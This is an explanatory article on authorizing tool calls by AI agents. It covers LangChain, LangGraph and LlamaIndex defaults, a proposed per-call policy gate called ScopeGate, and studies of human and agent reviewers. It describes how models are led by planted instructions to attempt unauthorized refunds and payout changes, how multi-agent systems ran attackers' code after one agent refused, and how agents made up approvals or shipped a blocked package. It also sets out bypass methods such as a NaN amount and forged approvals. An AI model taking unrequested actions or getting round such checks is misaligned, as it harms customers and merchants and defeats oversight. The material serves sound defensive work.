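In LangGraph, a component called ToolNode runs the tools. Suppose the model asks for a 900-euro refund on a 90-euro lamp. By default, four things happen:

1. ToolNode reads the tool's name and the argument values from the model's message.
2. It looks up the name among the tools the developer gave the agent. This is the capability gate.
3. The tool compares the arguments with its schema. An order number in the right format and a numerical amount pass.
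4. The tool's function runs and sends the refund.

A check on the values could run between the third step and the fourth, when the application has the complete call but has not yet paid. Mellafe Zuvic found nothing there that consults a policy by default. Older LangChain agents follow much the same path, except that a parser first extracts the call from the model's output.

LangChain's *ToolNode* documentation describes an optional function that can wrap each tool call, but none is set by default. ToolNode catches errors caused by invalid arguments and returns a description of the problem to the model.

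LangChain also has callbacks, which are functions it calls to report events such as the start of a tool call. Developers use them for logging and tracing. A check placed in a callback could run before the payment, but Mellafe Zuvic points out that LangChain runs the tool whatever the callback returns.

An error raised in the callback does not stop the refund either, because the setting that lets it interrupt the run is off by default, according to LangChain's *raise_error*. A copy of the callback code on Supermodel Tools' site shows that LangChain then only logs a warning. Unless a developer turns the setting on, a check that crashes lets the refund through. Security engineers call this failing open, as opposed to failing closed, where the control refuses the action when something goes wrong.

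LlamaIndex also looks up the tool's name and passes on the values the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex tells the model so and raises no security alert. A person reviews a call only if the tool's author has written that step.

Of the three, the Stripe toolkit handles real money most directly. Developers can choose which actions it offers and restrict the API key it uses. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and payment the model selects. Stripe also runs a remote service for agents, but Mellafe Zuvic could not examine what that service checks internally.

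### A rule for each call

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a control called ScopeGate, which stands between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- The policy lists the tool.
- Each restricted argument has a value from its allowed set.
- For a payment or refund, the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
- If the tool requires a one-time key, the application has supplied one.

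ScopeGate refuses every other call, including any call that causes an error during the check. No language model takes part in the decision. The one-time key identifies a single payment, so a payment system can recognize a repeated request and pay only once. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment system has to catch repeated requests itself.

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp has two orders, number 501 for the 90-euro lamp and number 502 for a 20-euro bulb. The shop's policy lists the refund tool, allows those two order numbers, sets a ceiling of 90 euros and requires a key.

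| Proposed refund | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 90 euros on order 501, with a key | Allowed | All conditions hold |
| 900 euros on order 501, with a key | Refused | The amount is above the ceiling |
| 90 euros on order 733, with a key | Refused | The order belongs to someone else |
| 90 euros on order 501, without a key | Refused | The key is missing |
| 90 euros on order 502, with a key | Allowed | The rule does not compare the amount with the order's price |

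The last refund is wrong, but it passes because ScopeGate tests each argument separately and the ceiling applies to the tool as a whole. The shop would need another rule that looks up the order's price. It would also need a running total, since two 90-euro refunds on the lamp with different keys would both pass. No rule of this kind can establish whether the lamp was broken.

### Why the policy must not come from the model

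ScopeGate depends on a list that the model cannot edit, so an injected instruction that changes the order number the model proposes cannot also change the list. If a model wrote or extended the list, the same instruction could corrupt both.

This can happen indirectly. For example, a developer might have the model extract an order number from the customer's email and store it as the allowed value. ScopeGate would then be comparing the model's output with itself. The shop should instead take the order numbers from its order table, using the account it matched to the customer. Mellafe Zuvic extends the requirement to every stage, including policies written with a model's help before the application runs, and wants the policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation. Similarly, a signed token between agents can show who sent a request but not that the values in it are allowed.

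ScopeGate ignores the reason for a call, so it treats a model that an attacker tampered with during training the same as one that has read a malicious email. It does nothing about harmful text in the assistant's reply, because replying involves no tool.

### Tests of the models and the rule

The missing check matters because models sometimes propose unauthorized calls. In a companion benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic gave 27 models a task along with planted instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the work. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 60.3%, and the 15 flagship models at a mean rate of 18.9%. The tests ran in a sandbox, where the test software blocked any real effect.

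The averages combine models with very different rates. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the action every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and both groups included models with high rates. The cheaper group consists of models that Mellafe Zuvic considered suitable for high-volume work, but the paper has no evidence of which models companies use in their agents. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the averages are not a reliable guide for developers choosing a model now.

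The wording of the planted instructions also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the instruction was crude and in 45.9% when it seemed to belong to the task, so a test with only crude attacks would have made the model look much safer than it was.

Mellafe Zuvic connected real LangChain tools to a simulated payment system and supplied a fixed model output calling for a change of a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change by default. With ScopeGate, the same call failed because the account was not in the allowed set. A companion test reproduced the default behaviour in LlamaIndex.

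ScopeGate then blocked all 48 unauthorized calls prepared to test it, which had disguised characters, wrong data types, altered tool names, unusual amounts or missing keys. An earlier version had allowed one of these calls because it refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. The call used the special value NaN ("not a number"), which passed because any such comparison with NaN is false. The current version allows an amount only if it is within the range, and NaN fails that check.

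In another test, a GLM-5.2 model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorized calls. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, five from each of two models.

The results are good evidence that the rule works as intended, but they come from the rule's designer and rely on mocked payments and small samples. The rule wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, which is compatible with a true wrongful-refusal rate of up to about 31%. In practice, that rate would depend on how up to date a company keeps its lists. A shop whose list lacked yesterday's orders would refuse every valid refund for those orders.

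### What LangChain leaves to the developer

LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to assume a model may use its credentials in any way their permissions allow. It recommends narrow permissions, read-only access where possible, sandboxes and several layers of defence. This is sound advice, but even a payment key limited to refunds normally permits them on any customer's order.

LangChain also states in its rules for reporting vulnerabilities that its frameworks are not designed to protect against a model that someone manipulates through its inputs. It accepts a report of prompt injection only if the injection exploits a flaw in the framework's code. The serialization flaw of December 2025 met that condition, but an improper refund through the default path would not.

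Some of the reasoning appears in draft threat models that John Kennedy, a member of LangChain's GitHub organization, proposed in 2026. In the draft for the core library, Kennedy (2026) writes that the framework checks the schema of a tool's arguments but not their meaning. In a draft for Deep Agents, another LangChain project, Kennedy puts tool calls caused by prompt injection out of scope and writes that the project's responsibility ends at providing approval gates. When a colleague asked why, Kennedy replied that developers may use any model, so the project cannot guarantee how the model behaves.

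That answer explains why LangChain makes no promises about models, but per-call authorization doesn't depend on such promises, because it works the same way whatever the model proposes. A better argument for LangChain's position is that only the shop knows which orders belong to which customer, so no framework could supply that policy. A framework could still refuse to run a payment tool until the developer supplied a policy, but this would burden developers whose tools do nothing risky and would break existing applications.

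### Where a check can run

LangChain does provide places for the missing check. Its middleware can run at six points, which LangChain's *Custom middleware* calls hooks.

| Hook | When it runs | Use in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| `before_agent` | Once, before the agent starts | Confirm who the customer is |
| `before_model` | Before each model call | Inspect the messages so far, or stop a run that has gone on too long |
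| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | Change what the model receives, or retry after an error |
| `after_model` | After each model response | Inspect a proposed refund before any tool runs |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | Check the order and amount, and refuse the call |
| `after_agent` | Once, after the agent finishes | Inspect the reply, when the refund has already gone out |

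Per-call authorization fits best in `wrap_tool_call`. Code in this hook receives the call before the tool runs and, unlike a callback, can block it. ScopeGate can run as this kind of middleware or as a separate program that tool calls pass through. Either way, it protects only the calls that go through it. For example, a developer who builds a custom graph with `ToolNode` has to attach the wrapping function to that node.

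If a reviewer can edit a refund before it is issued, the order of the middleware can determine which amount a value check tests. In LangChain's default approval mode, the reviewer edits the call before `wrap_tool_call` runs, so a check there tests the final amount. In a newer mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents, the review takes place inside the tool-call hooks. The developer then has to list the value check after the approval middleware, or it will test the model's proposed amount instead of the reviewer's.

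A reviewer's edits also need checking. In the April draft, Kennedy noted that an edit could change the tool's name and arguments without any enforcement of the schema. In the newer mode, LangGraph checks edited arguments against the schema for most tools, but it skips this check for tools whose developers defined the arguments in raw JSON.

### Approval by people

LangChain calls human approval one of the most effective guardrails for high-stakes decisions and suggests it for financial transactions. Its approval middleware pauses only for tools the developer has listed. If the shop adds a second payment tool and forgets to list it, that tool runs without review. ScopeGate, by contrast, would refuse the new tool by default until somebody wrote a policy for it.

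LangChain documents several ways in which approval can go wrong even when the reviewer decides correctly. A reviewer can answer in place of a tool, and the model treats that answer as a successful result. If a reviewer used this option to refuse a refund, the assistant could tell the customer that the money was on its way. In the newer mode, if a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others may run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering again runs those tools a second time. If one of them issues refunds, a one-time key would prevent a double payment, provided the payment system enforced it.

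Reviewers also approve requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions an agent proposed. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
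|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence linked to earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

LangChain's default approval request most resembles the second screen. More information helped, but it also made people slower and slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. The fourth screen's advantage over the third is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, but the study could not rule out a difference of zero.

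Many of the unsafe requests were harmful only because of something the agent had done earlier. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the underlying invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. ScopeGate would have the same difficulty, because it judges each call without considering where the file's contents came from.

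The rates might be worse at work. The volunteers were looking for unsafe requests, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe, while an employee at the shop might see hundreds of proper refunds before an improper one.

In one study, ordinary users also approved many actions nobody had requested. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions. Those who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the approval rate falls to about 32%, but the remaining approvals still include reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

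Yan also tested rules that users set in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group using these rules let through more of the unrequested actions, about 60%. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Some of the group were recruited after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Participants felt equally in control under all the arrangements, so a reviewer's sense of control is a poor sign that approval is working.

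Attention may also decline with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

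Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) did refuse several requests, but the agent then continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

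For a shop, these findings favour applying fixed rules first and sending reviewers only the cases the rules cannot settle, such as whether a photograph shows a broken lamp. The reviewer would need to see the email and the order record next to the proposed amount. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends checking whether approval works by measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit requests, and by giving them test requests with deliberate errors, which the system blocks before they take effect. If reviewers approve the test requests, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy gives it.

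## A LangGraph pipeline with a compromised reviewing agent

A developer can have another agent approve each action instead of a person. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass their results to each other. A shop could use one agent to read a customer's email, a reviewing agent to decide whether a refund is justified, and a third agent to pay it. The paying agent relies on the reviewing agent's approval. This adds a trust boundary inside the application, because the approval may be based on text that an outsider wrote.

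### Early attacks and newer models

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that outsiders could make multi-agent systems run harmful code. The tests covered AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three frameworks similar to LangGraph. When a user asked a system to open a malicious web page, it ran the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Each figure is an average over models from 2024.

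Ordinary prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems. The successful attacks exploited the reports that agents exchange about their progress and errors. An agent that had read the attacker's text passed it on in a report, and the rest of the system trusted the report because it came from one of its own agents. The researchers call the reporting agents confused deputies. In several runs, the system found a way to execute the code even after one of its agents had refused.

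Newer models do better, at least against a related threat. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and 12 multi-agent arrangements on harmful tasks. The harmful requests came from the user, so the tests don't cover planted text. Most of the multi-agent arrangements completed more harmful tasks than a single agent. GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks alone and 38% when a coordinator divided the work between two specialists. Each specialist received only a fragment of the task, which could look harmless. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks.

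But recent models still take each other's claims on trust. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In no case did an agent check another agent's factual claim against a source. In one negotiation, an agent reported that it had an approval and had filed the contract terms, but the lead agent found no record of the approval. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, and the release agent shipped it anyway. These runs had no outside attacker.

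A reviewing agent can give a false approval, or a correct warning that another agent ignores. Hagag and colleagues warn that safety judgments may become "advisory rather than binding" when the agents with the power to act run after the reviewer.

### The four-agent experiment

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens once a review has failed. They built a LangGraph application with four roles:

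- The Supervisor passes each task to the other three in a fixed order.
- The Researcher retrieves a document and summarizes it.
- The Validator reads the summary and approves or rejects the task.
- The Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records from the former energy company Enron.

The researchers call all four "agents", but only the Researcher and the Validator use a language model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The Executor made real changes to the database in a sandbox, which showed whether an attack had any effect.

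The four roles communicate through LangGraph's shared state. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, any step of a graph can write to any field of that state, and most fields keep only the latest value. If the Executor checks only that an approval is present, it cannot distinguish a forged approval from one written by the Validator.

Safin and colleagues gave the Executor two checks of its own. The first requires a signed token, a short record that a component creates with a secret key. Each token can be used only once, for one task. The second checks whether a separate policy permits the proposed action on the data it concerns, regardless of the Validator's output. With authorization on, the Executor acts only if both checks pass. This design applies per-call authorization at the end of a chain of agents.

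The test set had 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. Each task ran with three random seeds (the starting numbers for a model's random choices), so each condition had 108 safe trials and 72 unsafe ones.

### Bypassed reviews and unsafe actions

Two measures separate a failed review from actual harm:

- Unsafe action rate = unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out ÷ all unsafe tasks
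- Judgment bypass rate = attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack bypassed the Validator's review ÷ all attacked unsafe tasks

For the threat they call memory poisoning, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that wrote a forged approval into the shared state without calling the model.

| Authorization | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 72 ÷ 72 = 100% | 72 ÷ 72 = 100% |
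| On | 0 ÷ 72 = 0% | 72 ÷ 72 = 100% |

With authorization on, the compromised Validator still approved every unsafe task, but the Executor carried out none of them. It also completed all 108 safe tasks.

The bypass rate is 100% by construction because the replacement routine always skips the review, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could compromise a reviewer. The unsafe action rate without authorization was almost as predictable, since the Executor acted on approvals and the routine approved everything. The zero rate with authorization is more informative because it shows that the pipeline could prevent unsafe actions even when the reviewer had failed completely.

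The absence of unsafe actions in the main experiment needs careful interpretation, because the policy was a copy of the labels that the researchers used to grade the trials. The result shows that the Executor enforced its policy, but not that the policy could identify unsafe tasks by itself. The researchers repeated the test with a handwritten policy that had no access to the labels, and again no unsafe action ran. However, the same group wrote both the tasks and this policy, and the policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks.

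That perfect agreement also shows that the safe and unsafe tasks were relatively easy to tell apart. The handwritten policy is based only on the type of action and the data involved, so every unsafe task must have differed from the safe ones in at least one of these. The experiment therefore did not test cases such as a refund that is wrong only in its amount.

### What the signature contributed

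The researchers tested the checks separately to find out which one had stopped the attack. They assumed that the attacker had the signing key, so the compromised Validator could attach a valid token to each forged approval. This test used one seed, giving 24 unsafe tasks per condition.

| Checks in use | Unsafe tasks carried out |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24 of 24 |
| Signed token only | 24 of 24 |
| Policy check only | 0 of 24 |
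| Both | 0 of 24 |

Only the policy check stopped this attacker. The signature did not help because, as Safin and colleagues put it, a signature concerns "provenance, not permission". The policy check held because it did not depend on anything the Validator had written.

Using a single seed is a minor weakness because both checks follow fixed rules, so another run would probably give the same result. A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested only an attacker who had the key. An attacker without the key could not create a valid token, and the single-use rule should prevent them from reusing an old one. The researchers expect the signature to matter in that case but did not measure its effect.

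In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied attackers without the key. The attacker could plant text in documents and tool results but did not control any of the system's six agents. Attacks that spread through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. That rate fell to 2.8% when each agent signed its messages and attached a record of where the content came from.

The signature doesn't fully explain this drop. An agent misled by a malicious document can still validly sign the harmful message it writes. The record of origin may have contributed, but the researchers did not test it separately. They also used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a fixed set of attacks. Their result is still compatible with that of Safin and colleagues, because a signature can stop impostors but not a compromised agent that has a key.

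Designers therefore have to decide which components hold the key. Safin and colleagues used HMAC, which creates and verifies signatures with the same secret key, so any component that can verify a token can also forge one. Other methods use a private key for signing and a public key for verification.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses separate keys and checks policy before signing. When an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to allow it. If it does, the engine signs a token valid for a short time and a limited number of calls. A separate gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. A compromised reviewer could request a token but could not make one, and the signature would show that the policy engine had approved the call.

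This design still requires the engine's key to stay secret, and the researchers assume it does. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reports a similar limit in its own system. That system tied each token to one agent's identity, but a stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present that identity.

The policy can also have gaps. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system reduced the attacks' success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o, on this benchmark and a second one, were of three kinds. Some only required the agent to write something, so they involved no tool call. In others, the policy did not protect the argument that the attacker changed. In the rest, the policy protected the argument but had not marked the source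 of the attacker's value as untrusted. The system also reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that GPT-5.4 completed without any attack by 7.2 percentage points.

A policy check can lose its independence during a long run. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, many applications have a model replace the earlier messages with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines systems that derive their policy from the user's request. If the system derives the policy from the summary instead, planted text that influenced the summary can also influence the policy, even when the summarizer and the policy generator both work as intended. Safin and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their policy in advance.

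### A forged approval in a document

The other threat in the four-agent experiment was an indirect prompt injection, which Safin and colleagues call agent hijacking. The Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, a confidence score and a false claim about its origin. The Validator then read the Researcher's summary without knowing where the information came from. This is a more realistic test of a reviewer because the Validator's model makes the decision.

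The attack caused no unsafe actions, even with authorization off. The Validator rejected all 72 unsafe tasks, so the judgment bypass rate was also zero. But it also rejected 64 of the 108 safe tasks (59.3%) with authorization off and 53 (49.1%) with it on, apparently because the forged approval made them look suspicious.

The researchers attribute the lower number to variation in the model's decisions. With authorization on, the rate differed so much between the three seeds that the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 70%. Authorization itself cannot have lowered the number, because the Executor's checks can refuse a task that the Validator approved but cannot reverse a rejection.

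The forgery probably caused most of the wrongful rejections, since their number fell sharply when the researchers removed the forged claims. The exact share is unclear because the paper gives no rate of wrongful rejections for clean documents. In a shop, someone who could plant such a document might hold up about half of the proper refunds without obtaining an improper one. The unsafe action rate would not reflect this disruption.

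An Observer, added between the Researcher and the Validator to reduce the wrongful rejections, makes one more call to the same model. It is prompted to look for claims that somebody has already approved the task or that no further review is needed. The application removes those claims and passes the rest of the summary to the Validator. The Observer doesn't judge whether a task is safe, and it cannot approve or block anything.

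| Result with authorization on | Without Observer | With Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks wrongly blocked | 53 of 108 (49.1%) | 8 of 108 (7.4%) |
| Unsafe tasks approved by the Validator | 0 of 72 (0%) | 3 of 72 (4.2%) |
| Unsafe tasks carried out | 0 of 72 (0%) | 0 of 72 (0%) |

The Observer made the pipeline far more useful, but the Validator now approved three unsafe tasks. The paper suggests that the obviously forged claim had made the Validator more likely to reject any task. Once the Observer removed that claim, the Validator had to judge each task on its merits and made a few mistakes. The judgment bypass rate counts these approvals as bypasses, although some may have been ordinary errors on tasks that no longer contained the forged claim. Authorization stopped all three. Without authorization, adding the Observer could have reduced wrongful rejections but allowed a few unsafe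 actions.

The Observer removed the forged claim in 97.2% of the attacked trials. In a separate test, it correctly classified all 60 clean cases and all 60 attacked cases. Safin and colleagues warn against expecting such results elsewhere, because their forgery was conspicuous and always made the same kind of claim. They expect more plausible text could get some unsafe tasks past the Validator and make attacked documents harder for the Observer to distinguish from clean ones.

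The results for the Validator and the Observer also come from a single model. Another model might be more likely to accept a forged approval, or might approve more unsafe tasks once the forgery was removed. The policy check is less sensitive to both changes because it never reads the retrieved document and uses no model.

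## Why a failure in one component goes unnoticed by the others

In most of the cases so far, several components handled the attacker's data before it did any harm, and none of them reported a problem. There are five main causes: developers test components separately, the system loses track of where data came from as it moves, components trust whatever their own system produced, logs don't connect one step to the next, and the final answer often looks normal. Adding checks doesn't necessarily help, because several checks can miss the same attack.

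### Testing each part alone

Porat's attack on LangGraph combined two flaws that other researchers had also found, but only separately. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that appear only when an agent uses several tools together. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications and frameworks, including LangChain, Langflow and LlamaIndex, with 998 tools in total, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of them. Only 63 of the vulnerabilities involved a single tool, and the other 302 needed more than one.

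Their testing program, ChainFuzzer, starts from the possible damage and works backwards:

1. It searches each tool's code for a dangerous operation, such as running a command, executing program code, sending an SQL query or making a web request. It keeps the tool only if the tool's inputs can influence that operation, so a tool that always runs the same fixed command doesn't count. This left 199 tools.
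2. It looks for other tools that could supply those inputs. One tool might return a web address that another accepts, or write a file that another later reads. A language model then discards combinations that no realistic task would need. This left 2,388 candidate chains.
3. It writes a request that should lead the agent to call the tools in the right order. It compares the resulting trace with the intended chain and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
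4. It introduces test data, either in the user's message or in outside content, and checks whether the data reaches the dangerous operation.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, and testing the download tool alone would reveal no problem, even though the steps together lead the agent to run a stranger's program.

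302 probably overstates the number of separate mistakes. ChainFuzzer found 365 vulnerabilities but only 199 tools with a dangerous operation that inputs could reach, so some vulnerabilities must end in the same tool. A check inside one dangerous tool can therefore block several attack routes at once. Wu and colleagues recommend such checks, for example a list of permitted sites for a tool that makes web requests.

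Some of the vulnerabilities also matter only in certain settings. Across all the vulnerabilities, the test data came from the user in 225 and from outside content, such as a web page, in 140. A user who gets an agent to run a command on their own laptop gains no new access, but the same command on a company's server would be a break-in. For the largest group, the 121 that involved running commands, the researchers counted a test as successful if its data reached the function that runs commands, whether or not it had a visible effect.

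ChainFuzzer would not detect a refund of the wrong amount sent through the right payment service, because its list of dangerous operations does not include payments. Even so, the study shows that testing tools one at a time misses many serious weaknesses. Testing the chains is also practical, taking an average of 3.4 hours per application on one desktop computer.

### Losing track of where data came from

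In the four-agent LangGraph experiment, the Validator read a summary that did not show which statements came from an outside document. Merging several texts into one summary removes the record of who wrote what.

Storage can also hide where text came from. Wu and colleagues list files, database records, search indexes and caches as places where one tool stores data that another later reads. A saved file contains the text, but usually no record of whether a customer, a website or the shop's own staff supplied it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A component that receives text without a record of its source therefore lacks part of the information it needs to judge the risk.

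The effects can also outlast the original text. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, Henderson and Nagpal's draft for the security organization OWASP, points out that agents may have saved plans or goals based on bad data before anyone removes it, and these continue to influence later runs. An operator who deletes a malicious support ticket needs a record of what the agents derived from it to find and delete those summaries and plans too.

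### Trusting the system's own output

The serialization flaw of December 2025 endangered even applications that loaded only data they had saved themselves, because untrusted sources can influence that data. Developers tend to check data when it enters from outside but not when it passes between internal components.

Henderson and Nagpal describe a planning agent that falsely states that the finance department has approved mass refunds. A second agent acts on this statement and pays out thousands. This can happen without an attacker, because a model can make up the approval by mistake. OWASP calls the result a cascading failure and includes it in a list of ten major risks, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). According to the training company SecureFlag, the entry is about how a problem spreads and grows rather than what first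 caused it.

Monitoring can depend on the same trust. In another of Henderson and Nagpal's hypothetical examples, an attacker plants text in a financial news feed. A market-analysis agent passes on false information about the market, a risk agent raises the trading limits in response, and other agents make larger trades. The compliance monitor finds no violation because every trade is within the new limits. It would have caught the trades if it had compared them with limits the agents could not change.

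### Unconnected logs and normal-looking answers

After the attack on LangGraph's checkpoints, a database log might contain an unusual query and a server log might contain an unexpected command, but nothing would link the two. Inspecting the stored checkpoints would not help either, because the fake one was never stored.

The refund assistant could have the same problem even if every component keeps logs. The mail server records the email, the database records the lookup and the payment company records the refund. If each uses its own reference numbers, an investigator has to match the entries by time, which becomes guesswork when the shop handles many refunds at once.

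A user is also unlikely to notice the attack from the answer. In Pedro and colleagues' email attack, anyone who reviewed only the agent's answer about jobs would have seen nothing wrong. SecureFlag notes that the individual actions in a cascading failure can also look normal because they follow the system's own procedures. Asking the agent to explain itself may falsely reassure a reviewer, since OWASP's list also includes persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions.

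### What three checks are worth together

Suppose an application has three checks, and each one misses 10% of attacks. The share of attacks that get past all three is the first check's miss rate, times the share of those missed attacks that the second check also misses, times the share of attacks that get past both that the third misses. In every row of this table, each check could miss 10% of attacks when tested alone.

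| How the errors overlap | Calculation | Attacks missed by all three, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% | 1 |
| Each later check misses half of what got past the earlier ones | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% | 25 |
| All three miss the same attacks | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 10% | 100 |

The combined rate could even be zero if the checks had no blind spot in common. The separate miss rates therefore only place the combined rate between zero and 10%.

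Checks that use the same model are likely to share errors, because wording that causes an error in one role may also cause one in another. In the four-agent experiment, the Observer and the Validator both used Gemma 4. Checks built on different technologies can also share errors if they examine the same text. For example, a polite request for a refund on somebody else's order could pass both a keyword filter and a trained classifier. Errors also carry over when one check uses another's output. If a summary omits a suspicious sentence, a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot flag it.

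A check is more useful when it relies on different information from the component it checks. For example, the wording of an email doesn't affect a rule that compares the order number with the shop's order table. Henderson and Nagpal recommend "four-eyes approval", in which a second agent must verify critical actions. The second agent may add little if it uses the same model and reads the same messages as the first. Henderson and Nagpal also recommend an independent policy check between planning and execution, which has a better chance of catching what the agents missed.

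Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that defences aimed at single points rarely combine well, and they list combining prompt-injection defences as an open problem. A developer can at least run the same attacks through every check and count those that all of them miss. Some of these attacks should be written for that particular combination of checks, as a real attacker's would be.

Even a very low combined success rate for attacks offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But about 999 of those attempts would fail, which gives the operator many chances to notice the attack if the application records them.

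### What would make a failure visible

Four kinds of record would address the gaps described above. The table applies them to the customer with the broken lamp.

| What to record | Example from the refund assistant | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier for the whole run | The email, the order lookup and the payment all have the same number | Which email led to the payment |
| The origin of each argument | The model wrote the amount after reading the delivery note | An outsider's text may have influenced the amount |
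| Refused calls as well as completed ones | A policy check refused a 900-euro refund | Somebody may be testing the limits |
| The order of the calls | The assistant requested a refund on an order it never looked up | The run departed from the usual procedure |

OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a longer guide to AI security, recommends using identifiers to connect steps across agents and sessions. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already provides the basic method by giving each run a trace identifier and each step its own identifier within that run. The trace identifier helps only if every component passes it on. If LangGraph doesn't send it to the payment company, that company's records can't be connected to the run through it. Checkpoints must also save the trace identifier so that a run resumed the next day can be linked to the email that started it.

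OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* extends OpenTelemetry with agent events, such as tool calls and memory writes. It also extends OCSF, a common format for security events, so that a company's existing security software can read the records. OWASP still labels the standard a work in progress. Its sample records include the tools an agent called and the data it accessed, but not where each argument came from.

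OWASP has also adopted the Agent Control Standard (ACS), which defines points where an agent platform can apply a policy while the agent runs. According to Business Wire, the policy check can allow, deny or change an action before it takes effect. Both standards let developers record a decision next to the action it concerns, but applications may not follow them.

The origin of an argument is the hardest of these to record. The source is clear when ordinary code copies an order number from a database, but when a model writes the number after reading an email, a policy and an order record, the application can record what the model read but not which text determined the result. Wu and colleagues suggest passing data between tools as structured objects, labelled with the tool that produced them and whether the content came from the user or from outside. An application could mark everything the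 model writes after reading outside text as possibly influenced by it, but for the refund assistant that would cover almost every refund.

OWASP recommends recording the identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint of the content) for each retrieved passage that reaches the model, and logging every change to the document collection and who made it. An investigator could then trace a strange answer to a particular document and find out how that document entered the collection. This would also help distinguish a planted instruction from a model's own mistake.

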